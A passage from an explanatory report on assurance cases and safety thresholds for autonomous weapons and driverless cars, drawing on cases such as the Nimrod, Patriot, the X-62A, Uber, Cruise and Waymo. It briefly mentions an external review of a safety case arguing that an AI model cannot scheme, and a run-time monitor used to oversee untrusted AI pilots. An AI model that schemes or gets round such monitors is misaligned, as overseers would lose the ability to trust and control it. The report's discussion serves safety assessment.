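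Those reasons come from knowing how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the checking of a design into three tasks. Engineers show that the specification meets the safety requirements, that the finished system matches the specification, and that anything extra in the system does no harm. A maintenance mode that opens the lock for cleaning would be one such extra, and testers who only ran missions might never switch it on.

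Engineers who understand how the vehicle works can also tell when old evidence no longer applies. If the army raises the speed limit to 60 km/h, the vehicle covers almost 17 metres while the lock responds. With the position error, it needs about 32 metres, so the 30-metre margin is too small. The engineers can work this out in a minute, but someone who had only the record of clean drives could not.

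Prior confidence from the design also lets developers build the case in stages, although early users of the system still face more risk than later ones. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing is enough for the first year, when few copies are in service, and a first year without failures then supports operation in the second. They report that Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, criticises this approach when it rests only on tests and experience, but accepts it when there is justified confidence to start from.

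Bloomfield and Rushby consider this depth of understanding currently infeasible for machine learning. The case above avoids the problem because the lock does not depend on the vision software, but a case that the vehicle will not shoot a farmer inside its area would have to rely on that software.

### Why one overall score is a poor guide

A single percentage for confidence in the whole case can be misleading, though a busy official might prefer one. Bloomfield and Rushby once proposed calculating it by multiplying the confidence in each part. Five subclaims at 95% each would give 77%, but deleting one subclaim would raise the score to 81%, even though the argument would then be incomplete. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the method for general use. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they replaced it with one that accounts for how a claim breaks down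 into subclaims. They also cite a study of 12 earlier scoring methods by other researchers, which found that every one could give implausible results.

Counting defeaters is no more reliable. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure that compares the number resolved with the number raised, such as 18 out of 20. A team could raise another 80 trivial defeaters, dismiss them all and report 98 out of 100. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording why each one was included or dismissed, what it assumes and how much it could damage the argument.

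A claim that states a limit on the failure rate is more useful to a reviewer than either score, because she can check it against the trials and a higher failure rate would prove it wrong.

### Templates and standards

The templates for Dstl cover five areas: safety requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a sensor that uses machine learning, and changes to the system over time. Bloomfield and colleagues intended them to support a writer's own reasoning, not to be filled in like forms. The templates list likely defeaters, and the team held two workshops where defence staff and outside experts looked for more. For the sensor, writers argue both from trials and from how developers collected the data and trained the component.

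The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers the learned component in more detail. In its six stages, engineers working on the patrol vehicle's vision network would define what the network is for, set its safety requirements, justify the data, justify the training, verify the finished network on data that its developers had not used, and check that it still works once installed in the vehicle. AMLAS provides an argument pattern for each stage. But it starts from safety requirements already set for the whole vehicle. If engineers forgot to require that the vehicle recognise people under a plastic sheet, the network could pass every stage and the vehicle could still fire at them.

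UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle and its support, including maintenance. It lists many topics, and developers must address each one or explain why it does not apply. An independent assessor must then assess the safety case. The standard does not prescribe a driving test or a maximum crash rate, so two companies could both follow it and aim for different levels of safety. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds once vehicles are on the road. The third edition, from 2023, extended coverage of self-driving trucks.

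The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook recommends assurance cases in section 5.2.7. It tells test teams to break top claims into smaller ones, gather several kinds of evidence, answer defeaters and develop the case along with the system. It suggests AMLAS for learned components. It also warns that cases take a lot of work, become unwieldy for complex systems, and leave overall confidence hard to judge. The section does not say who should have the power to reject a case.

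There is little proof that following any of these guides makes machines safer. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, acknowledged that its own list of objectives for autonomous systems still had a much stronger basis in theory than in practice, although several projects had used it.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had finished the aircraft's safety case only about two years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air pipe. The danger had been part of the design for decades, and a careful safety case should have revealed it.

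Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, without making this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the case without having read the reports.

The strongest general objection to assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved and can choose evidence that fits that conclusion. Hobbs reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without confirmation bias. A well-drawn argument tree may even make the problem worse, because it makes a weak argument look like careful engineering.

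If the Nimrod team had recorded defeaters under the rules of Assurance 2.0, nobody could have called its safety case complete with so many hazards unresolved. But a team that believes its aircraft is safe may not think of the important defeaters, or may dismiss them too easily. There are also few published examples to learn from. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) covers only six safety arguments from a search of two decades of papers, many of which did not mention defeaters.

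Independent challenge addresses the bias more directly, provided that the challengers read the case closely and aren't just asked to sign it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside team's review of a safety case for an AI model. Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, checked every element for defeaters, and then criticised each other's work. The team found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms and unresolved defeaters.

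Live updating deals with another of the Nimrod's problems, that a long safe record can hide changes in the risk. For example, the patrol vehicle's program could record every position error above 10 metres and reopen the case if such errors became more common. Someone needs the time to read the data and the authority to lock the guns.

Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases", to remind writers to look for danger. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people who knew the aircraft.

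### Do reviewers find the flaws?

Fault seeding, or planting known flaws, could test the reviewers of a safety case as well as the testers of a machine. Few such experiments seem to have been published, which is a serious gap because safety cases depend heavily on human judgement.

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, had two of their team look for faulty reasoning in three real safety cases. One was for a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe. In nine pages of diagrams, one reviewer marked 15 problems and the other marked 18, but only four were the same. This was partly because one reviewer marked every repeat of one type of fallacy while the other stopped after the first few. Even without that type, they marked 13 problems between them and agreed on none.

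Some of the problems were obvious once pointed out. The case gave four reasons to believe that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but three of these were only statements that someone had specified parts of the training. On a case for storing nuclear waste, however, one reviewer found no problems and the other found three. They later agreed that the reasoning in one of those three was sound.

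Nobody knows how many flaws both reviewers missed. The reviewers judged the form of the arguments, not the safety of the systems, and two people are too few to show how reviewers perform in general. But the results are a good reason not to rely on one reader. The army could learn more with little effort by planting flaws in copies of the patrol vehicle's case. For instance, it might change the speed limit from 40 to 60 km/h and see how many reviewers notice that the 30-metre margin is no longer enough.

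### What a reviewer should be able to answer

Reviewers often have to dig the argument out of a mass of documents, and writers tend to assume that they know the system as well as its developers do, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025). An outsider still needs access to the raw logs to check that the evidence is genuine. But she should be able to answer the following questions from the assurance case alone, and record any that she cannot answer as an open defeater:

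- Exactly what event does the claim rule out, how rare must it be, and who chose that limit?
- Which version of the vehicle does the claim cover, and in which places, weather and speeds?
- If everything below a claim in the tree were true, could the claim still be false?
- How many trials did the program run in total, including failures and any that it left out?
- Which assumptions would make the vehicle dangerous if they were wrong, and who checks them during use?
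- Who looked for defeaters, what did they find, and why did the program dismiss the ones it dismissed?
- How much risk do the accepted doubts add up to, and which official accepted it?
- What observation in service would show that the claim is false, and who would then have to stop the vehicles?

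## How safe is safe enough, and does delay count as a risk?

Even a perfect assurance case shows only that a machine meets a safety limit, and somebody has to choose that limit. For driverless cars, the main candidates are the crash rate of the average human driver, the rate of a careful and competent one, a set margin below the average, and a fixed rate that does not depend on human performance. Carmakers aim for the "absence of unreasonable risk", which does not settle which limit to use.

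### One car, several verdicts

Suppose that 70% of driving takes place in dry daylight, 20% in the dry after dark and 10% in heavy rain. These invented figures are injury crashes per 10 million miles:

| | Dry, daylight | Dry, dark | Heavy rain | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 20 | 40 | 60 | 28 |
| Careful and competent driver | 10 | 15 | 30 | 13 |
| Driverless car | 5 | 15 | 80 | 14.5 |

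The car crashes about half as often as the average driver, so it passes the first test. It narrowly fails the careful-and-competent test. It would meet a fixed limit of 20 but not one of 10, and it falls far short of being ten times safer than average, which would require a rate of 2.8.

If the company keeps its cars off the road in heavy rain, their rate falls to 7.2. A careful driver's rate over the same dry miles is 11.1. The cars therefore pass that test and the fixed limit of 10 without any change to their software, but they still aren't ten times safer than the average driver.

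The average driver is a weak benchmark because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A careful driver who switched to this car and used it in all weather would crash slightly more often overall, and more than twice as often in heavy rain.

### Careful and competent driving

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle drives "safely" if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard". The transport secretary must set out what that means in a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to match the safety of careful and competent drivers and to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

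The Department for Transport's draft in *Automated vehicles* (2026) chose careful and competent driving as the minimum standard for driverless cars. Four years earlier, the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had put forward three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through his own fault, and anything safer overall than the average driver. Everyone they consulted wanted driverless cars to be safer than people in general, but they disagreed beyond that. In the department's public workshops, people accepted the careful and competent standard more readily once they understood that it was higher than average driving.

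The department rejected a higher safety standard partly because nobody had defined one, and partly because it expected one to delay cars that might save lives. It also decided against a numerical target. Early fleets will be too small to prove much, some police forces' crash records are unreliable, and crash statistics arrive only after the minister has had to decide.

Its ten draft principles mostly describe behaviour instead, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard for lane-keeping systems, requiring them to match the skill of a driver who qualifies to train as a driving examiner. Good behaviour is easier to test than a crash rate, but a car could satisfy an examiner for a whole day and still hit someone once in 100,000 miles. To find out whether cars that behave well also have few crashes, Britain will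 need the yearly monitoring that the Act requires. The consultation ran until 9 September, and the government plans to put the statement before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association.

### Ten times safer, and nowhere worse

Families for Safe Streets, an American group founded by crash victims and bereaved relatives, thinks any human benchmark is too low. In Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026), the group compares using one to judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as no seat belt. Its *Safety First, Always* proposes a "Gain & Guard Rule", which would require a company to show, before full commercial release, that its cars' rates of deaths, injuries and crashes are at least ten times lower than human drivers' on average, and no higher than human drivers' in any set of operating conditions.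 The car in the table fails both parts, the second because it does worse than human drivers in rain.

A stricter threshold needs more evidence. By the zero-failure formula, a fleet would have to drive 2.75 billion miles without a death to show that its death rate was a tenth of the human rate. That is ten times the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated for showing that it matched the human rate. Showing the same tenfold improvement for reported injuries would take a more manageable 39 million miles without one.

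The second part of the rule is harder to check. Showing that the death rate in heavy rain is no worse than the human average would take 275 million miles of driving in heavy rain alone. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), a review by a contributor to the framework who supports it, raises this problem and suggests judging safety in each set of conditions by injuries, crashes, insurance claims and traffic violations. But these may not rise and fall with deaths, since a car that rarely scrapes a bumper could still fail to see a pedestrian at 40 miles per hour.

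### What should a weapon be compared with?

The obvious comparison for an armed robot is a soldier. In section 5.6.1 of its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends using the training and proficiency standards for people as baselines for machines that do the same tasks. It warns that such standards may not exist or may not apply, and that some need an expert to interpret them. Armies have standards for how well a recruit must shoot or drive, but no comparable figure for an acceptable rate of shooting civilians by mistake, which is the standard a reviewer most needs.

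Human error rates in combat are poorly known. To calculate one, an army would have to count both the wrongful attacks and the times soldiers could have made one but didn't, and nobody records every time a soldier rightly decides not to shoot a farmer. Some wrongful attacks also go uncounted because investigators cannot reach the site or because a report lists a dead civilian as a fighter.

Unrecorded mistakes can reverse a comparison between soldiers and robots. Suppose an army records 12 wrongful attacks in 100,000 foot patrols, and a robot makes 25 in the same number. The robot appears about twice as dangerous. But if the army discovered only a quarter of its soldiers' wrongful attacks, they actually made 48, nearly twice as many as the robot. The robot's own log does not solve the problem, because a robot that mistakes a farmer for a fighter will record him as a fighter.

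A better method is to put soldiers and the robot through the same staged encounters, though the soldiers would probably make fewer mistakes than in battle because they would know nobody was going to shoot back. Even if the result were fair, people could still disagree about the threshold. A robot can wait for a second look in situations where a soldier who waited might die, which is a reason to hold the robot to a higher standard.

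If a commander would otherwise have used an existing munition, such as an artillery shell, the right comparison is with the shell and the judgement of whoever aims it. But it is hard to know what the army would have done. If soldiers would have made 10,000 patrols a year, with one wrongful attack per 2,000 patrols, they would have made five such attacks. Robots with half that rate of wrongful attacks, but cheap enough to send on 60,000 patrols a year, would make 15.

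The law of war does not set an acceptable error rate. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). An army whose robot makes fewer mistakes than its soldiers could therefore still break the law by omitting a feasible precaution that would have prevented many of the remaining mistakes. Human performance is a useful minimum standard, but meeting it cannot replace the duty to take precautions.

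### The people who die while regulators wait

A stricter threshold takes longer to reach, and in the meantime people go on dying in cars that humans drive. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) tried to count these deaths by comparing two policies for the United States: letting consumers have driverless cars as soon as the cars were 10% safer than the average driver, or making them wait until the cars were 75% or 90% safer.

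In simplified form, the number of lives saved in year $t$ is

$$L_t = D_t \, s_t \, g_t$$

where $D_t$ is the number of deaths there would be without driverless cars, $s_t$ is the share of miles that the cars drive, and $g_t$ is the fraction by which they cut deaths per mile. The full model, which Kalra and Groves' *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) documents, also allows for ordinary cars getting safer, for people travelling more, and for whether companies can upgrade cars they have already sold. Users supply all these figures themselves. The model works out the consequences and does not predict which figures will turn out to be right.

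RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures that the researchers ran:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, against the average driver | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

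In the early-release scenario, the cars become about 90% safer by 2035. Over 15 years, early release saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the scenarios, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Over 30 years, waiting never reduced deaths, and its effect ranged from little difference to more than half a million additional deaths.

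Much of this follows from the assumptions. If the cars are safer than people from the first day, then every mile they drive in place of a person saves lives on average, and waiting can save more lives only if it makes later cars much safer or much more popular. Kalra and Groves found that waiting saved almost as many lives when cars improved quickly without widespread use. They thought such improvement implausible in 2017, but it is less implausible now that developers can train and test cars in simulated traffic designed to cause crashes.

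The policy also assumes that a regulator can tell when a car is 10% safer. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, that would take billions of miles of driving, so the regulator would be acting on a belief that might be wrong. At 37,000 road deaths a year, cars that were actually 10% more dangerous than human drivers would cause about 37 extra deaths a year if they drove 1% of all miles, and almost 3,000 if they drove 80%. The argument for early release is therefore much stronger for small fleets than for unlimited sales. Families for Safe Streets takes a similar position, accepting supervised pilots for cars that are two or four times safer than human drivers.

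Kalra herself thought the right answer was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the research.)

### The Pentagon's counter-drone memo

Delay can also lead to deaths in war, if a weapon that would have stopped an attack is still in testing. On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the use of counter-drone equipment at American bases and other domestic sites. In it, he told the officials who approve such equipment to treat delay as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Much of the equipment is not autonomous, but reviewers of autonomous weapons face the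 same choice between further testing and earlier use.

ExecutiveGov lists the memo's main instructions. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. When tests point to "low or manageable risk", officials are to give interim, conditional or time-limited approval, so that troops can start using a system while others finish the paperwork. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If an office does not answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's front office. The department added in a release that the memo does not authorise compromises to public safety (reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*).

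Hegseth issued a corrected copy, dated 5 November, of the counter-drone guidance. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes changes only to the route for completed legal reviews, which now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. Officials must still record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction".

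Hegseth is right that delay should count as a risk. A reviewer who considers only what a weapon might do wrong ignores the harm from attacks it would have stopped. But reviewers who count delay still need a failure rate for the weapon.

Suppose testers of a counter-drone gun want six more months. In that time there is a 10% chance of an attack that would kill five people and that the gun would have prevented, so waiting leads to 0.5 deaths on average. If troops use the gun now, they will fire it 200 times, and each serious error will kill one person. Using it now is better only if fewer than 1 shot in 400 is a serious error, and testers would need about 1,200 trials without one to show this with 95% confidence. The risk of delay determines how safe the gun must be, but testers still need the trials to find out whether it is that safe.

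"Low or manageable" is not defined by a number. The paperwork also pushes officials toward approval, since the published accounts describe a signed explanation for a refusal but nothing similar for an approval that ends badly. An interim approval could work like a stage in evidence-based licensure if it had an end date, named the permitted sites, and listed the events that would cancel it. If officials kept renewing it, troops would go on using a weapon that nobody had finished testing.

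### Who gains from speed, and who is exposed?

In February 2026, border officers at Fort Bliss in Texas used a laser on loan from the Pentagon to shoot down party balloons they had mistaken for drug cartels' drones, according to *Defending the Homeland*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. Nobody had coordinated the shooting with the Federal Aviation Administration, which then briefly closed the airspace around El Paso's airport. The memo did not cause this, since it came seven months later, and people chose the targets. But the shooting exposed airline passengers to a risk they had no part in accepting.

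The same split can occur with an armed robot. If it saves ten soldiers a year but kills three more farmers than soldiers would have, it saves seven lives on balance, but the farmers' families will not judge it by that total. Supporters of faster fielding can fairly reply that soldiers' lives count and that delay may also lead to civilian deaths, for instance when enemy drones attack a town. A reviewer should therefore ask for separate estimates for each group as well as the net figure. Similarly, under the British draft principles for cars, no group of road users should bear a disproportionate increase in risk.

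Estimates of what an enemy will do are also hard to check. In the example of the gun, lowering the estimated chance of an attack from 10% to 1% would change the threshold from 1 in 400 to 1 in 4,000 and raise the number of clean trials needed from about 1,200 to 12,000. The decision can depend on that one estimate, which may rest on secret intelligence and come from the office that wants the weapon. Reviewers could ask for an estimate from someone with no stake in the purchase, and for a comparison of past forecasts with what happened.

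### A supplier that thought its product was not ready

In 2026 Anthropic said that current AI models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. It sought assurances that nobody would use its Claude models for them. The government refused any restrictions, The Next Web reported in October, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

The government's answer addresses who decides how the military uses a model, not whether the model is reliable. A reviewer could test Anthropic's claim only for a particular task, such as telling farmers from fighters through a given camera, and against a stated failure rate. Anthropic knows how its models fail in general, but not necessarily how they would perform under an army's conditions. Still, its warning deserves more weight than a sales promise would, because the company loses business by giving it. A program that built such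 a model into a weapon should record the warning as a defeater in its assurance case and address it with trials.

### Weapons that nobody can predict

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objects to some weapons however well they perform on average. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, a demand it repeated in March (ICRC, 2026). In a joint appeal with the UN secretary-general, its president gave weapons controlled by machine-learning algorithms as an example, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Taken literally, the demand would rule out a robot whose neural network chooses its targets, even if it had completed a million patrols without a mistake.

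Testers have good reason to look beyond the average error rate. Two robots might each wrongly attack someone on 1 in 10,000 patrols, but one makes nearly all its mistakes in dust, while the other makes them at random, for reasons nobody can find. A commander can keep the first robot at its base when wind is likely to raise dust. She can't tell which of the second robot's patrols will be dangerous, although the law requires her to take precautions in each attack.

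Ordinary weapons are somewhat unpredictable too. A gunner cannot say exactly where a shell will land, but he knows how widely shells scatter and can aim far enough from a village to avoid hitting it. The word "sufficiently" allows for a robot whose makers can similarly give its failure rate for each set of conditions and explain most of its failures.

The harder objection to a ban is that more civilians could die under it if robots made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Whether they would depends on how well their record in one place predicts their performance in the next war, against an enemy looking for flaws. That prediction deserves little confidence for a learned component that nobody understands, so the Red Cross has the stronger argument for now. Its argument would be weaker against a weapon that engages only incoming missiles over open sea.

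*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that states at a conference in Geneva in November 2026 agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the coalition Stop Killer Robots, warned that postponing a binding treaty "puts civilians and humanity at risk".

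## What has persuaded outside reviewers, and what has failed to?

Outsiders have had to judge several autonomous weapons and vehicles. Later accidents and studies revealed much of what the first evidence missed, though the public record is far better for cars than for weapons.

### Patriot missiles in 2003

The US Army took its Patriot air defence system into the invasion of Iraq after years of tests and exercises. Patriot's software classifies the objects its radar tracks, and in automatic mode it can fire unless the crew stops it. The exercises had repeatedly exposed a weakness in Mode IV, the coded radio signals that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves, but nobody fixed it before the war.

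In March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. An American pilot also mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed its procedures, according to Aviation Week's *Aerospace Daily & Defense Report*. But Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's operational test office, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when the coalition controlled the sky.

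The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found wider failings. Its task force was "puzzled" that a proper repair of the known fault in Mode IV had never attracted enough support. Patriot batteries also received little information from other air defence systems. The army had trained crews to trust software that suited heavy missile attacks, but in this war friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by 4,000 to 1. The board recommended more control for operators and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Patriot stayed in service, and the Pentagon classified the full report.

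The weapon had done well by the usual measure. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board counted eight clear successes and a probable ninth. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, so the two wrongful shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 flights. An exercise with 100 friendly flights would have had about a 1 in 200 chance of including a wrongful shootdown. The army's best warning was the much more common failure that preceded such shootdowns, in which an aircraft could not identify itself. Testers had seen that failure many times, but their evidence did not persuade anyone with the money to act.

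### AI pilots on the X-62A

In December 2022, the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began letting machine-learning agents fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board. The program had made 21 test flights by September 2023, when the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the testing, Edwards Air Force Base reported. The safety pilots never had to take over, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*.

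Most of the people who judged these flights worked for the organisations that ran them. The best-known senior reviewer was Frank Kendall, then secretary of the air force, who rode in the aircraft in May 2024. The Associated Press reported afterwards that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons. The dogfight tests continued that year, according to DARPA's *ACE*.

Kendall's conclusion went well beyond the evidence. By the zero-failure formula, 21 clean flights show only, with 95% confidence, that safety pilots would have to take over on fewer than about 1 flight in 7. Even that is generous, because the engineers changed an average of almost 5,000 lines of code per flight, so no single version flew anywhere near 21 times. The flights also tested whether the AI could manoeuvre safely near another aircraft, which is a different skill from deciding whom to shoot, and nobody has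 disclosed who won the dogfights.

The flights do support the narrower claim that a team can test software it does not yet trust if it has a run-time monitor it does trust. The X-62A has a monitor of this kind, a safety trip system, and the Air Force Research Laboratory credits it with letting engineers change an AI agent and fly it again within hours.

### Drone boats and other weapons since 2025

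In April 2025, the US Navy's drone-boat office announced a successful demonstration of the software that controlled boats made by BlackSea Technologies, and called it "a major step forward". Within three months, three of the navy's tests went wrong.

The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* cites a Wall Street Journal finding that in May, more than a dozen boats using software from the weapons company Anduril shut themselves down because they were not following their instructions. In another test, a BlackSea boat suddenly accelerated while under tow, capsizing the support boat that was towing it and throwing that boat's captain into the water. Then, in a July test off California, a BlackSea boat and one from its rival Saronic collided when one stalled and the other hit it and vaulted over its deck. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, traced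 both accidents to a mixture of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software.

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris said it stood behind its product's safety. The navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents.

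Two of Anduril's Altius drones also crashed in air force tests in Florida, one of them after falling 2.4 kilometres. In August 2025, one of the company's interceptor drones crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* describes the company's long reply. Anduril said that it fails "a lot" and runs thousands of tests a year, and that reporters had picked out a few setbacks without their context. It had fixed the boats' software fault before testing resumed, and an Altius with a launch problem flew two days after engineers found the cause.

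This is a reasonable defence of testing, since a developer whose tests never fail is probably not testing hard enough. But a reviewer can learn little from it about the failure rate. Anduril called the reported incidents "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests, according to DroneXL (2025). If Altius had crashed twice in 300 comparable flights, the 95% upper confidence limit on its crash rate would be about 1 in 48. To calculate the real limit, a reviewer would need to know how many flights each version made and in what conditions.

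The accidents did not put the buyers off. DroneXL reports that on the day of the crashes, the Pentagon announced a $50 million contract for testing, training and support of Altius. *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the navy drove a BlackSea-type boat with a warhead into the hull of a retired ship, and that days earlier a Saronic boat had become the first American drone boat to make a one-way attack in combat, at Bandar Abbas in Iran. In September the navy ordered 30 medium-sized uncrewed vessels from three companies at about $40 million each, as Ceder (2026) reported in *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs*. The earlier faults may have been fixed, but the public can't tell which later tests reassured the buyers.

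The April demonstration did not show what happens when boats and software from different companies have to work together at sea. In one later project, the Defense Innovation Unit accepted two boats from the shipbuilder HII after government-led assessments of their autonomy and trials in degraded conditions, according to MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* (2026). But the account comes from HII and includes no failure counts.

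### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

Uber gave Arizona almost no evidence before testing its self-driving software on the state's roads, because Arizona asked for almost none. The company's main safeguard was a person in the driver's seat. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found from the car's recordings that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it could not predict her path. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.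 When a collision was imminent, the software delayed braking for a second, which Uber had programmed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

The driver had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named that as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for weak risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, and Arizona for its lack of oversight. Arizona suspended Uber's testing, and Uber sold the self-driving business in 2020.

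Uber lacked evidence of how well its drivers supervised its test cars. People who supervise automated systems are known to become inattentive, yet Uber seldom checked the recordings from the cameras it had pointed at its drivers. It could have found out how reliable they were as a safeguard by staging mistakes for them to catch, or even by watching a few hours of the recordings.

### Cruise loses its permits

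Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, had much better evidence than Uber. In September 2023 it said its cars had been in 65% fewer collisions in their first million driverless miles than human ride-hail drivers would have been. A month earlier, California's Public Utilities Commission had let it charge for rides across San Francisco at any hour, despite objections from the city's fire department.

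On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. When Cruise staff met the state's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day, they played a video of the crash. The department later said it had seen only the part up to the first stop, but Cruise insisted it had played the whole recording. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that Cruise's staff had relied on the video to show the dragging instead of mentioning it, and that a poor internet connection may have interrupted the playback.

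The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing a danger to the public and misrepresentation. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to the federal road regulator for incomplete crash reports and admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

Cruise's crash statistics had missed the danger because they counted collisions, and the worst of this woman's ordeal came after the collision. A car should normally pull over after a crash, and a million miles would include very few cases of a person trapped underneath, so only a deliberate search was likely to find the flaw. Cruise might have kept its permits if it had described the flaw plainly on the first day. Regulators have to rely on a company's account of its own failures, and they can hardly keep doing so once they believe the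 company left out the worst one.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that grew out of Google's project, has by far the largest public record. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by June 2026, according to Waymo, which compares their crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts in this table follow from the differences and percentages that it publishes, and the intervals treat the human rate as exactly known:

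| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo cars | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that federal rules require every operator to file. They include crashes regardless of who was at fault, and injuries to anyone involved. For the human benchmark, Waymo uses police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Anyone can download the mileage, the list of crashes and the benchmark data and repeat the calculation.

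The intervals account only for chance, not for a badly chosen benchmark. They also combine data from every software version since the service began, so they are weak evidence about the latest one. The serious-injury figure is also sensitive to single crashes. Waymo leaves a crash out of that count if it can't get the police report in time. If three such crashes turned out to involve serious injuries, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%, which is still large.

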